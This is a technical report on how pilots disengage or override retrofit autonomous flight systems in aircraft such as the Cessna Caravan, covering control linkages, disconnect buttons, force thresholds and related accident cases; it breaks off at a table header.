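# Pilot override and mode confusion in retrofit autonomous co-pilot systems for aircraft

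## Autopilots, added autonomy systems and optionally piloted aircraft

An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a pilot on board. Some companies are trying to produce one by adding an autonomy system to an existing aircraft, often the Cessna 208 Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that carries small loads of cargo between regional airports. The added hardware and software can fly some or all phases of a flight without a pilot's hands on the controls. For now, the companies intend to keep a pilot in the cockpit alongside a system that can taxi, take off, cruise and land.

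### From control surfaces to flight plans

*Flight Controls*, a handbook chapter for pilots from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, describes the surfaces that rotate an aeroplane. The elevator on the tail controls pitch, raising or lowering the nose. The ailerons on the wings control roll, raising one wing and lowering the other. The rudder controls yaw, swinging the nose left or right. On small aircraft, rods, cables and pulleys connect these surfaces to the pilot's wheel and pedals. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's inputs go as electrical signals to a computer, which moves the surfaces. Thrust, the push of the engine, and pitch together determine the aircraft's speed and whether it climbs or sinks.

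Trim causes a disproportionate amount of trouble for its size. An aircraft flies hands-off only within a narrow range of combinations of attitude, speed and power. Outside that range, the pilot has to keep pushing or pulling on the controls. Trim removes this load, usually with a small hinged tab on the trailing edge of the elevator. Airflow over the tab holds the elevator where the pilot wants it. If the trim is wrong, the nose moves as soon as the pilot or autopilot releases the elevator.

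Several layers of automation can sit on top of these controls. Stability augmentation damps unwanted motion without steering the aircraft. A yaw damper, for example, makes small rudder movements to stop the nose swinging from side to side. An autopilot holds or changes the flight path. Its computer calculates the control movements, and motors called servos make them. According to the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a chapter on modern light-aircraft cockpits, the autopilot in most general aviation aircraft controls only pitch and roll. Some aircraft also have autothrust, which manages the engines. A flight director does the harder calculations, such as how to intercept a course in a crosswind, and shows the result as bars on the pilot's attitude display. The pilot can follow the bars by hand or engage the autopilot to follow them. A flight management system stores the route and sends guidance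 to the layers below it.

To turn the aircraft to a heading of 270 degrees (due west), the pilot sets the heading with a knob. The flight director compares it with the present heading and bank, selects a turn direction and a bank angle (usually 30 degrees or less), and the servos move the ailerons. This happens only if the autopilot is in heading mode. A mode is a state of the system that determines how it behaves and what a given pilot input will do. According to the FAA chapter, an autopilot in heading mode "will fly the selected heading until fuel starvation." It does not follow the programmed route, as it would in navigation mode.

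Even a capable autopilot leaves many tasks to the pilot. Pilots taxi and take off, and the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), an advisory circular for makers of large transport aeroplanes, includes the concept of a minimum height after take-off below which the crew may not engage the autopilot. Some autopilots can land, but the pilot still decides whether to abandon a landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The pilot also talks to air traffic control and enters the changes controllers ask for. Pilots must also deal with faults, including their own mistakes in setting up the autopilot. For example, a light-aircraft autopilot in vertical speed mode that is set to climb faster than the engine can sustain will fly the aircraft into a stall, in which the wing loses much of its lift.

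### What an added system takes over

Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, calls its first product continuous autopilot engagement. The autopilot stays on from taxi and take-off through braking and rollout, "with a single pilot on board for abnormal procedures," according to the company's description, quoted in *FAA approves Reliable Robotics' path to autonomy certification* from AOPA, an American pilots' association. FLYING Magazine's *Reliable Robotics Demos Automated Flight System in FAA Trials* reports that the system operates the engine controls as well as the control surfaces and has redundant hardware and software. Nexithon Technologies' *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation* (2026), an investors' blog post, says that the system also starts the engine and that the pilot monitors through a touchscreen.

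Merlin, a Boston company, wants its system to handle the radio as well. New Atlas' *Autonomous aviation system aims for pilot-free cargo aircraft* describes satellite, inertial and radar sensors combined with language software meant to understand air traffic controllers and answer them. Ryan (2026) reports in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* that by August 2026 New Zealand's regulators had completed a software-verification review covering both flight control and automated communication. The review is a step towards certification, but the system is still far from being approved to carry passengers or freight. Nearly all public descriptions of these products come from their makers, or from reporters relaying them, so they are a better guide to what the systems are for than to how well they work.

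A pilot using an ordinary autopilot flies the aircraft and delegates parts of the flight. An added autonomy system is meant to fly from gate to gate and leave only the exceptions to the pilot. Because the exceptions are the hard part of the job, this is a larger change than the number of extra automated flight phases suggests.

Drones avoid the problem of shared controls because they have no cockpit where someone could take the controls or misread the displays. Newly designed autonomous aircraft can also avoid much of it. NBAA, a business aviation association, contrasts the many air-taxi developers that see piloted vehicles as an interim step with Wisk, which has made more than 1,600 test flights over five generations of its electric aircraft. A company designing a new aircraft can choose every control and display with the automation in mind, whereas engineers who retrofit a Caravan start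 with a wheel, pedals and an instrument panel that Cessna laid out for a human flying the aircraft.

An aircraft with an added autonomy system may still need a pilot on board in daily service. Reliable flew a Caravan with nobody on board in November 2023, but the first approval it is seeking, a supplemental type certificate, is for flights with a pilot in the cockpit. Regulators use this certificate to approve a major modification to an already certified aircraft type.

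### Who is on board, and who is on the ground

On an airliner, two pilots divide the work. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the instruments, usually works the radio, and speaks up when something looks wrong. The FAA circular still lists this role under its older name, "pilot not flying". On small cargo aircraft, one pilot often does both jobs. Aerospace Testing International describes contract routes where a lone pilot may fly for as little as an hour and a half a day, often at night and at lower altitudes than jets use.

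A safety pilot is on board to watch the system and take control if needed. When the startup Xwing announced an autonomous Caravan flight in 2020, Fortune (2020) noted that a human was on board, ready to take back control in an emergency. Test flights have since become much longer. In September 2026, Joby Aviation flew an aircraft 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina, and the safety pilot made no control inputs, according to AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026).

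A remote pilot supervises or commands the aircraft from the ground. When Reliable flew an empty Caravan, the remote pilot, Danah Tommalieh, was 50 miles away at the company's headquarters. The flight lasted about 12 minutes, including taxiing, and Aviation Week reports that a team of visual observers stood by on the ground.

The two roles can overlap. Daleo (2026) reported in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program* that Reliable began flying a Caravan at Albuquerque's main airport in October 2026, under a federal programme that collects data for future rules. According to Nexithon Technologies, a safety pilot is on the aircraft and another pilot supervises from more than 700 miles away. An arrangement like this raises a question about authority, meaning who or what can move the controls at a given moment and whose command prevails in a conflict. If the remote pilot can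 send commands as well as watch, that authority could lie with the safety pilot, the remote pilot or the autonomy system.

### The makers' sequence

Merlin plans to introduce autonomy in stages, which its chief technical officer, Tim Burns, describes in Runway Girl Network's *Merlin Labs sees incremental path to pilot-free passenger flights*. The first stage is "human pilot + Merlin Pilot", followed by "single pilot + autonomy" and eventually no crew, which Burns calls "a very long game" for civil flying. In the first stage, the system handles navigation, communication and repetitive tasks, and provides a continuous cross-check. Burns says the limits are certification and trust, not technology.

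Merlin has a $105 million contract with US Special Operations Command to develop a way to fly the Lockheed Martin C-130J, a four-engine transport, with a reduced crew. *Merlin Receives $8.9 Million for C-130J Autonomous Flight Program* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a further $8.9 million order is moving the programme towards ground tests and flight demonstrations. For large cargo aircraft, Merlin again begins with a safety pilot, partly because these flights yield data for certifying the fully autonomous configuration. The pilot is a safeguard and presumably also a source of evidence, since any intervention shows when a human judged the system to be wrong.

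Reliable Robotics has fewer crew to remove because a Caravan can already fly with one pilot. Its sequence goes from one pilot with an always-on autopilot to no pilot on board and a supervisor on the ground. The company presents both stages as a single technology, saying that the "always on" autopilot makes remote piloting from gate to gate possible.

Reliable's timetable has been slipping. In July 2023 its chief executive, Robert Rose, told AIN (2023), an aviation news service, to expect the first supplemental type certificate in 18 to 24 months. In October 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies, the company still estimated 18 to 24 months to its first approval, with the move to a ground-based pilot at least three years away. These estimates are a weak basis for predicting when approval will come, but they suggest that the stage with a pilot on board will last long enough to matter in its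 own right.

### Two sets of hands

When a machine can fly the whole trip with a pilot on board, both can move the same control surfaces, and the pilot can intervene by disengaging the system or overriding it. Disengaging the system switches it off so that it no longer moves the controls. Overriding it means opposing or altering what it is doing without first disengaging it, for example by pulling back on the wheel while it is commanding a descent. The American rule for transport aeroplanes, in the eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, requires a quick disengagement control for each pilot, and the FAA circular defines override in essentially the same way as here. Neither was written for the Caravan, however. Aviation Week's *FAA OKs Reliable Robotics’ Certification Basis For Autoflight* reports that Reliable's approval falls under Part 23, the rules for smaller aircraft.

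The distinction matters in practice even with today's autopilots. If a pilot presses on the wheel with altitude hold engaged, the autopilot may trim in the opposite direction. The FAA chapter tells pilots never to "help" an engaged autopilot, and says that doing so has ended in loss of control and a crash in more than a few cases.

It is also somewhat unclear whether the pilot or the machine is the backup in Reliable's system. The company keeps a human on board for abnormal procedures, which makes the human the backup. It also sees its technology as a backup safety pilot that would prevent crashes in which a pilot loses control or flies a working aircraft into the ground. Both descriptions can hold at different moments of one flight, but they place conflicting demands on the design. A system that catches pilots' mistakes may sometimes have to resist the pilot, while one that relies on the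 pilot to catch its own mistakes has to give way.

A transcontinental flight on which the safety pilot touches nothing is a good result for the system, but the pilot must stay ready to intervene for hours. The FAA chapter warns that automation easily leads to complacency. This is instructors' advice about ordinary autopilots, not an experimental finding. With an added system, however, it applies to more of the flight, because the pilot must also monitor the system during take-off, when the aircraft is low and there is little time to recover from a fault.

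Suppose an added autonomy system is landing a Caravan when a truck drives onto the runway. The outcome depends on the answers to three questions, which recur throughout the rest of this report.

- **Can the pilot take control?** The aircraft has to respond to the button or the pull on the wheel, promptly and without a lurch that makes matters worse.
- **Does the pilot know what the system is doing?** It may still be descending, or it may have begun its own go-around. If the pilot believes it is in one mode and it is in another, that mismatch is mode confusion.
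- **Does the pilot intervene at the right times?** Someone who has watched hundreds of good landings may wait too long, and someone who distrusts the machine may seize the controls from a go-around that was going perfectly well.

Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. For example, a pilot who thinks the system is already off has no reason to press the disconnect button, however well designed it is.

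## How an added system moves the controls

If a truck drives onto the runway while the autonomous system is landing the aircraft, the pilot will probably pull back on the wheel. How the aircraft responds depends on how the wheel is connected to the elevator. Engineers have tried three arrangements. A robot in the cockpit can move the pilot's own controls, motors can pull on the cables that run from those controls to the tail, or computers and electric actuators can replace the cables.

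### A robot in the cockpit

Aurora Flight Sciences, an aircraft developer in Virginia, built a robot that flies with the same controls as a human pilot. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, funded the work through its Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS) programme. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Siri, Land the Plane*, DARPA wanted a system it could add to any existing military aircraft within 30 days, without extensive modifications or a new flight control system. Aurora demonstrated the robot in a Caravan in October 2016. FlightGlobal reports that it physically handles the yoke (wheel and column), rudder pedals and thrust levers, and that a human pilot supervised from the right-hand seat.

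When the robot's computer commands the nose down, the robot pushes its yoke forward, which moves the elevator through the same cables a human pilot would use. A linkage joins the two yokes, so the pilot's yoke moves too, much as it would if a human copilot were flying. If the pilot pulls back, the linkage carries that force to the robot's grip, and the pilot and robot can end up working against each other. The outcome would depend on how firmly the robot holds the yoke and whether it releases it when it meets resistance. Aurora does not appear to have published either detail.

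Cutting the robot's power leaves the control cables intact, so in principle the pilot still has a mechanical path to the elevator. However, the robot is still holding the yoke. The pilot can push it aside if its joints swing freely without power, but if gears or brakes hold them in place, the robot jams the controls. The aircraft's own cables and pulleys can also jam, with or without a robot installed.

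In a Boeing 737 simulator, Aurora's arm turned the dials and flipped the switches of the airliner's autopilot and automatic landing system, and a camera on the arm checked the settings. The arm also moved the throttles and, after touchdown, engaged reverse thrust one engine at a time. It did not move the yoke. Mobility Engineering Tech's *DARPA's ALIAS Successfully Lands a Boeing 737 Simulator* presents this as a way to land when the pilot is incapacitated.

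A conscious pilot who objected to that landing would be overriding Boeing's autopilot, not the arm. If the pilot disconnected the autopilot, the arm could switch it back on. A robot that works the switches therefore needs a way to detect that a human has taken over. A camera can show that a switch is off, but not who turned it off or why.

The pilot can also redirect the robot without touching the yoke, by entering a new altitude, speed or heading on a tablet or by giving voice commands. The robot stays engaged, so this counts as overriding, but the pilot does not have to overpower it. Both methods are slower than pulling on the yoke, which matters if a truck is already on the runway.

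Aurora's equipment weighed 44 pounds in the 737 simulation and 250 pounds in the Caravan. Smithsonian Magazine notes that removing the co-pilot and the seat left the Caravan's overall weight virtually unchanged. It also left only one person to physically override the system if needed. When Aurora demonstrated a fully automated landing on a Diamond DA42, a small twin-engine aircraft, a safety pilot oversaw it, and the simulated runway was at an altitude of 3,000 feet, which left plenty of room to recover.

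ROBOpilot, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed with DZYNE Technologies, grabs the yoke, pushes the rudder pedals and brakes, and reads the gauges. Its advantage is that the aircraft needs no permanent modification. The companies now seeking civil approval for autonomous Caravans have nevertheless chosen to modify the aircraft.

### Motors on the existing cables

An ordinary autopilot acts on the machinery behind the control wheel, so it doesn't need to grip the wheel. Aircraft Systems Tech (2017), a reference site, describes servos as independent devices, one for each control channel, that integrate into the regular flight controls. Engineers call the usual arrangement parallel. The US patent *Helicopter Force-Feel and Stability Augmentation System with Parallel Servo-Actuator* (2006) describes a conventional autopilot whose servo attaches directly to the existing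 flight control and works alongside it.

With this arrangement, the flight computer lowers the nose by sending an electrical signal to the elevator servo. The servo's motor typically turns a drum that pulls on the elevator cable. The cable connects the elevator to the column, so the column slides forward without anyone touching it. A pilot with a hand resting lightly on the wheel can feel how the system is moving the elevator without looking at a display, but cannot tell why.

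When the pilot pulls back, the force travels along the same cable to the servo. Many light-aircraft servos have a clutch that slips if the pilot pulls hard enough, and a way to release the motor from the cable when the autopilot switches off. Until the clutch slips or the motor is released, the pilot and the motor pull against each other.

After a power cut, the pilot can use the same control cables as in an unmodified aircraft, provided that the motor disengages. Aircraft Systems Tech states a general requirement that servos leave the control surfaces free to move when the autopilot is off. A servo that seized while still attached would lock both the column and the elevator. *Actuator with declutchable output lever*, a patent document that covers helicopter controls among others, describes a system that automatically separates the actuator's output lever from its shaft when it detects a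 jam. The document does not show that any autonomous Caravan has such a system.

Merlin's system almost certainly uses servos on the existing controls. In the slide presentation *Civil & Military Certification Programs*, Trank (2024), the company's senior certification manager, states that the Caravan keeps its conventional flight controls and surfaces, and lists servos for the elevator, rudder, ailerons, elevator trim and power lever. If the cable from the column to the elevator stays in place, a servo that moves the elevator must also move the column, wherever the servo sits along the cable.

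When a pilot overpowers the elevator servo, the trim servo may still run in the opposite direction, as it can with an ordinary autopilot. Merlin does not appear to have published what its trim does when a pilot pulls against the system.

Trank's list also includes position sensors, but no servos, for the flaps, aileron trim and rudder trim. The system uses these sensors to check that the aircraft is configured correctly for take-off, which suggests that the pilot still sets these controls by hand. Merlin describes the automation as running from take-off to touchdown, whereas Reliable's also covers taxiing before and after the flight.

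The evidence for Reliable's system comes from the company's chief executive and a patent. Aerospace Testing International describes "fly-by-wire software" that moves the Caravan's cables and pulleys. The phrase is a little misleading, since the wires carry the computer's commands and the pilot still flies through the cables. Robert Rose, the chief executive, says that the cable system is "single channel" and that Reliable adds highly redundant actuation on top of it. This means a second motor can take over if one fails, but a broken or jammed cable affects both the motors and the pilot.

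*Selectively engageable detent system for aircraft operation* (2024) is a patent that GreyB, a patent research firm, lists as Reliable's. It covers several possible designs, including one in which a motor moves the same throttle lever as the pilot. It also addresses a problem with sharing a lever. Engine levers often have detents, small mechanical stops that keep a pilot from accidentally pulling the lever too far, for example into the position that cuts off the fuel. A pilot can deliberately get past a stop by lifting a catch or pushing the lever sideways, but the stop blocks a motor that can only move the lever back and forth.

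The patent's solution is retractable stops. An actuator pulls them out of the motor's way, and a spring can push them back when the actuator loses power. The patent recommends this arrangement for aircraft with a pilot on board, because manual flight is then the likely fallback. In one version, the stops withdraw only while the motor is moving a lever past them. This would protect a pilot who grabs the lever in a hurry, since trying to reduce power without the stop in place could shut down the engine.

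A pilot in Reliable's Caravan very probably sees the wheel move. The patent suggests this, though the Caravan flying today may work differently, and so do Rose's account and a study Reliable did for the US Air Force. Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics Study Examines Autonomy For Large USAF Aircraft* reports that Reliable concluded large aircraft would need only actuators, flight computers and adjustments to the control cabling. There is no public information on where the Caravan's servos attach or what releases them.

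### Replacing the cables with wires

Skyryse, a Californian company, removes the mechanical controls. Its first product is a modified Robinson R66, a light helicopter with a single turbine engine. A reporter for AIN (2024) found that Skyryse takes out the cockpit controls and many pushrods and bellcranks (pivoting levers that change the direction of a push), rather than bolting something onto the existing controls "like a fancy autopilot", as the reporter had expected.

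In an ordinary helicopter, the pilot steers with a cyclic stick that tilts the main rotor's thrust, changes lift with a collective lever, and controls the tail rotor with pedals. Skyryse replaces all of these with one stick between the front seats and two touchscreens. AIN (2025) reports that there is also a backup display and that the pilot can fly from either seat. The stick sends signals to computers, which command actuators. Vertical Aviation International's *Flight Control Reimagined* describes actuators on the swashplate, the tilting ring that sets the angle of the rotor blades, and triply redundant systems with different designs, so that one flaw is less likely to disable them all.

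When the computer is flying, its commands go to the same actuators. No rod joins the stick to the rotor, so when a pilot pulls on the stick to stop a descent, the pull reaches the computer only as a signal. The software determines whether that signal cancels the descent, only adjusts it or has no effect. Even a two-handed pull may do nothing, though a light touch may be enough to take over. Skyryse does not appear to have published the rules for resolving such a conflict.

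The loss of the rods also changes what the pilot feels in ordinary flying. In a mechanical helicopter, a stick close to its stop warns the pilot that little control remains in that direction. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026), which proposes extra certification rules for the Skyryse R66, notes that this warning may disappear because the stick's position no longer consistently corresponds to that of the rotor's actuators. The agency wants the system to make the crew "suitably aware" when control approaches its limits, and defines "suitable" as a balance between necessary warnings and nuisance ones. A companion proposal, the US Department of Transportation's *Special Conditions*, covers how the flight control system announces its state of control.

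Designers of fly-by-wire aircraft can restore some of the lost control movement. In one design, motors move the pilot's controls to match what the autopilot is doing, as cables would. The pilot takes over by moving a control a set distance from where the motors put it and holding it there for a set time. This software threshold replaces the contest of force between pilot and autopilot, and designers can tune it, but the pilot has to know about it.

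Skyryse's design has no long cable runs to jam, although its actuators and stick still can. Sikorsky, which also replaced rods and pulleys on its optionally piloted Black Hawk helicopter, uses electric actuators that the makers call "jam free", according to ASDNews' *Collins Aerospace Joins Sikorsky in Revolutionizing Approach* (2019). But if all electrical power fails, a pilot without rods or cables cannot control the rotor. Skyryse's design therefore depends on redundant power supplies to maintain the connection that steel provides in a Caravan.

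FlightGlobal reported that Skyryse applied for its supplemental type certificate in April 2023 and planned to bring the helicopter to market by 2025. The FAA was still proposing rules for it in August 2026. Goldstein writes in *Skyryse Advances SkyOS Toward FAA Certification* that the programme is in its final phases and that Skyryse converted and flew a Black Hawk in 91 days.

### Merlin Pilot in late 2026

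Merlin calls its combined software and hardware Merlin Pilot. According to FLYING Magazine's *GE Aerospace, Merlin Join Forces on Autonomy*, sensors and cameras feed data to the flight control computers, the software determines the response, and actuators move the control surfaces. The system can also generate another route if something disrupts the flight, or assist with an emergency landing.

Merlin's main test aircraft is the Caravan, which it has been flying in New Zealand and the United States. The company reported an autonomous landing at Oshkosh, Wisconsin, in July 2026. *Autonomous Cessna Caravan Air Ambulance To Be Tested By U.S. Military* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Merlin also says the system has flown on at least four types of aircraft. In a demonstration in Morocco, a Caravan will fly to a remote site, pick up simulated casualties and return. Merlin intends the aircraft to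 continue on its authorised plan if it loses its communications link, so a person on the ground would not always be able to correct it.

Approval has taken longer than the company planned. Trank expected the New Zealand certificate for the Caravan in the last quarter of 2025. That October, AIN (2025) reported that regulators had reviewed about half of the flight control computer's data in the software audit. The software-verification review was not complete until August 2026.

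The C-130J, a military transport, is further behind. In 2024, Trank listed demonstration flights for the third quarter of 2025. Merlin finished the preliminary design review in March 2026 and the critical design review, which examines the detailed design, in June. Ryan reports that, as of November, installation and ground testing were still to come and the company had announced no date for flight demonstrations. The contract's $105 million is a ceiling, not money already awarded.

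In the current phase of the C-130J work, Merlin will evaluate how crews interact with the system and how it responds to equipment failures, first in simulation. This should produce some of the evidence missing for the Caravan, but the results may not fully apply to it, because the C-130J has hydraulically boosted controls and two pilots, and Merlin is tailoring the installation to that aircraft. For both aircraft, the company has published much more about what the system can do than about how a pilot stops it. Trank lists the Caravan's individual servos but doesn't mention a clutch, a disconnect button or the force a pilot needs to overpower them.

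### Reliable's system in late 2026

Reliable first showed its system on a Cessna 172, a four-seat light aircraft, in 2019, and then moved to the Caravan. I-Connect007's *Reliable Robotics Remotely Pilots Aircraft from Private Control Center* describes early test flights in which a remote pilot flew from the control centre while a safety pilot on board monitored the aircraft. AIN's *Reliable Robotics Flies Cessna Caravan Without a Pilot on Board* (2023) reports that the later flight with nobody on board was from Hollister, California, and that the company remotely loaded the waypoints and the altitudes for the route.

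By May 2024, Reliable had run five million hours of simulation, according to Aerospace Testing International, and expected to need many hundreds of hours of real flying. Simulation lets the company try combinations of wind, loading and control failures that would be impractical to fly. The published account does not cover how often or how a simulated pilot intervened. A second certificate, for remote piloting, will cover the control station, the radio link to the aircraft and the equipment for avoiding other traffic.

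The most recent flights are at Albuquerque, where airliners and military aircraft share the runways. Daleo reports that, according to Reliable, the Caravan taxied, took off and landed autonomously. More flights are scheduled through the end of the year, and the company's airline subsidiary plans to carry cargo from Albuquerque to Santa Fe and to Durango, Colorado.

It is unclear whether a safety pilot was aboard in October. Ryan (2026) notes in *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* that the FAA's announcement didn't specify this or how long the flight lasted. The investors' blog post from Nexithon Technologies places a safety pilot on the aircraft, which would fit Reliable's earlier practice. A safety pilot was therefore probably aboard, although the post comes from a party with a stake in the company.

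If there was a safety pilot, the public record does not show what that pilot could do. The touchscreen is for monitoring, according to the same blog post. Reliable does not appear to have published how the pilot disengages the system, how much force an override takes, or whether the remote pilot can re-engage the system afterwards. Its agreement with the FAA on which rules apply to the approval does not make these details public.

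The detent patent allows for flights on which the pilot works the throttle while the computer handles other controls, so authority can differ between levers. It also classes remote piloting as a form of autonomous flight, because the same actuators move the controls whether a computer or a remote pilot gives the command. If the Caravan works this way, a safety pilot who sees the power lever slide back cannot tell from the lever whether the computer or a remote pilot moved it.

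## How a pilot disengages or overrides the system

Because the makers of retrofit systems have published so little about how a pilot disengages them, the most useful guide is the FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C, on flight guidance systems. It covers transport-category aeroplanes, mostly airliners and larger business jets. The circular offers guidance on meeting a binding rule, and the FAA will consider other ways of meeting it. The FAA revised the circular in 2016 and has since added a second set of changes, so some details of the 2016 edition may be out of date.

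Neither the rule nor the circular covers helicopters such as Skyryse's. When one company asked the FAA to include helicopters, the agency replied in the Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) that it might consider doing so in later rulemaking. The rule and circular do not cover the Caravan either, but servos on its cables raise many of the same mechanical problems as servos on an airliner, and the circular discusses those problems in detail.

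### The disconnect button

The main way to disengage an autopilot is to press a button on the control wheel, within reach of the pilot's thumb or a finger. The pilot should be able to find it without looking, and to press it without shifting grip while the other hand is on the thrust levers. Pressing it should not nudge the wheel. Designers should also allow for situations where the wheel is far off centre or under heavy load, and the pilot may need the other hand to press the button.

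The FAA specifies a single-action switch on the thrust lever for disengaging autothrust. The stated aim for the autopilot is to disengage it quickly "with a minimum of pilot hand/limb movement", and requiring a second press or a confirmation message would defeat that aim.

Making a button easy to press also makes accidental presses more likely. The circular recommends keeping it clear of nearby switches, such as those for the radio and trim. It also suggests using a control's shape, stiffness and position to prevent mistakes. Pilots who changed aircraft types have confused the autothrust disconnect with the button that commands a go-around. Retrofits could recreate this problem if a cargo airline's pilots fly both modified and unmodified Caravans.

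### When the button does not work

A manufacturer has to assess what happens if the system stays engaged after the pilot presses the disengage button. If the assessment shows a need for another way to disengage it, the FAA accepts an engagement switch that the pilot can move to "off", a disengage bar on the autopilot's control panel, or the trim switch on the wheel. The alternative should be independent of the main button and within easy reach, and the manufacturer has to consider whether it could fail without anyone noticing until a pilot needs it.

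The FAA does not count circuit breakers as a means of disengaging the system. It does not explain why, but a likely reason is that breakers are small, look alike and often sit outside the pilot's normal line of sight, so the pilot has to look away and take a hand off the controls to pull one. Pulling a breaker may also cut power to something useful, such as the disengagement warning. A breaker can still work as a last resort. AAIB (2022), a bulletin from Britain's air accident investigators, mentions a 1991 flight on which the crew of a BAe ATP, a twin-engine turboprop, could not disengage the autopilot until they pulled its breaker.

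The bulletin mainly covers a 2021 cargo flight to the Isle of Man, also in an ATP. At about 250 feet on the approach, the co-pilot pressed the disconnect button. No warning tone sounded and the controls resisted, yet both pilots' displays showed the autopilot disengaged. The commander took over and felt the same resistance. He then held down a second button on the wheel, which declutches the servos, and the controls came free. He kept holding the button until the aircraft landed.

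Investigators found no definite cause. The company responsible for the autopilot's design identified one possibility, in which the contacts inside the disconnect switch bounce and send several rapid pulses. The autopilot computer then disengages while the clutches keep the servos attached to the controls. In that case, the displays would have correctly shown that the computer was disengaged, but not that the servos were still attached. The pilots could also have overpowered the servos, whose clutches slip at 44 pounds of force for the ailerons and 50 pounds for the elevator.

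The original design let either pilot's declutching button release the servos, whichever autopilot was on. Some pilots who were not flying pressed the button by accident, so in 1990 the manufacturer offered a modification that tied each button to one autopilot. After an earlier failure to disengage, in 2017, the manufacturer told crews to hold the button down, but the new checklist contained no warning that on modified aircraft one of the two buttons might do nothing. The operator of the 2021 flight has since restored the original arrangement on its fleet.

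Crews in this position tend to try whatever controls are within reach. On another ATP flight (AAIB, 2016), the pilots pressed the disconnect buttons, a trim switch and the autopilot's main switch, which can only turn the autopilot on.

The ATP cases suggest that the disengage button in a retrofit system should act on the servos as directly as possible. If the button only sends a request to the flight computer, it may fail when the computer does. A switch that cuts the current to the servo clutches does not depend on the computer.

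Some hardware may stay attached to the cables even after a successful disengagement. One commenter on the 2006 rule worried that these parts could jam the controls. The FAA replied in the Federal Register that it regards anything still attached after disengagement as part of the aircraft's primary controls, which are covered by their own rules on jams.

### The warning and the jolt

When an autopilot disengages, a pilot has to start flying at once. The American rule therefore requires a visual and an audible warning, distinct from all other cockpit warnings, whether the pilot or the system disengaged it. The sound should last long enough for the crew to recognise it, but not so long that it drowns out conversation. Autothrust disengagement requires only a caution, which is one level below a warning.

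Under the circular, the alarm should continue until someone silences it by pressing the disconnect button, re-engaging the autopilot or using another acceptable method. Allowing re-engagement to silence it makes sense when everyone who can re-engage the autopilot is in the cockpit. But if a remote pilot can re-engage an added system, the alarm could stop before the safety pilot has understood it, and the system would be flying the aircraft again.

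Disengagement can also jolt the aircraft. The eCFR defines a transient as a disturbance in the control or flight path that is inconsistent with the crew's inputs or the conditions outside. A minor transient may cause some physical discomfort, but the crew can handle it easily and safety margins are not significantly reduced. A significant transient may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. Disengagement must cause no more than a minor transient in normal conditions, and no more than a significant one in rarer conditions or after a failure.

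Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, objected that a definition based on injuries was open to interpretation. The FAA kept it because the same wording defines its categories of equipment failure, which leaves less to the judgement of individual officials. Some judgement is still needed, because dropping the nose by two degrees for a second has almost no effect on safety in cruise but could use up the whole safety margin just before touchdown. An added system that stays engaged through take-off and landing has to disengage smoothly at heights where many pilots would already have switched off an ordinary autopilot.

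A jolt at disengagement often happens because the autopilot has been countering a force the pilot hasn't noticed. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, the autopilot may use more and more aileron to keep the wings level, and the aircraft rolls when the autopilot disengages. The FAA wants an alert before this happens, which its circular calls "bark before bite". The alert should come early enough for the pilot to take hold of the controls and disengage the autopilot deliberately.

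### Pushing against an engaged system

The FAA describes an override as an action meant to "prevent, oppose, or alter" what an engaged system is doing. Dassault, a French aircraft maker, argued during the 2006 rulemaking that an override should not count as a normal event, because pilots are responsible for knowing their equipment and using it correctly. The FAA replied in the Federal Register that several accidents and incidents had begun with an override. A pilot may have to avoid another aircraft, or may want to "assist" an autopilot that seems slow, and the result has to be safe in either case. The FAA's argument is also the stronger one for a retrofit system, because a pilot who sees a truck on the runway is likely to pull on the controls before doing anything else.

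The circular accepts two designs. In one, the autopilot disengages when the pilot applies a significant force, one consistent with an intention to overpower it. On some aircraft types, 25 pounds at the column or wheel qualifies, except during approach. In the other design, force does not disengage the autopilot, but overriding it must not create a hazard, including when the pilot abruptly lets go.

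The threshold has to be high enough that a pilot who bumps the column while climbing into the seat doesn't disconnect the autopilot. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board's *In-flight upset due to unexpected seat movement, McDonnell Douglas MD-11* (1994) describes a flight on which a moving seat pushed the column. The autopilot disconnected, and the upset that followed injured people on board.

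On some aircraft, the FAA has accepted higher thresholds for approach, landing and go-around, again to reduce nuisance disengagements. An unwanted disengagement is worse near the ground, where pilots have less time to recover and are more likely to have their hands on the controls. Some airliners also engage several autopilots for landing, which raises the force needed to overpower them. But landing is also when a pilot may most urgently need to override the system, and a higher threshold makes that harder.

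A high threshold also creates a risk, because the pilot's force builds up before the system disengages. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1999) describes a 1997 accident in which the captain of a Japan Airlines MD-11 pulled on the control column while the autopilot was engaged. This autopilot disconnected when the elevator moved too far from the commanded position. By then, the captain was pulling with about 50 pounds of force, and the aircraft responded abruptly to all of it. The loads on board swung between +2.78 g and −0.5 g, and a flight attendant later died of her injuries. *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014), by the pilots' union ALPA Japan, disputes the official account, including the finding that the captain overrode the autopilot.

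The NTSB concluded that a design that disconnects when pilots apply force would have prevented this upset and a similar one in 1996, but it accepted that some threshold is needed to avoid nuisance disconnects. For the same pull, a lower threshold makes the system disconnect sooner, when less force has built up, so the jolt is smaller.

### A push against the trim

An autopilot with a force threshold for disengagement stays engaged if the pilot's push remains below that threshold. Suppose an aircraft is flying level at 120 knots, with its autopilot holding altitude and set to disengage at 25 pounds of force, as felt by the pilot at the column. These numbers are illustrative.

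The pilot wants to descend and pushes forward with a steady 20 pounds of force. The elevator servo opposes this with 20 pounds in the nose-up direction, so the aircraft stays level. Automatic trim relieves the servo of steady loads, so it starts running nose-up and takes over 2 pounds of the load each second. After ten seconds, the trim carries all 20 pounds of the servo's load.

| Time | Pilot | Servo | Trim | Net force if the system disengages and the pilot keeps pushing | Net force if the system disengages and the pilot lets go |
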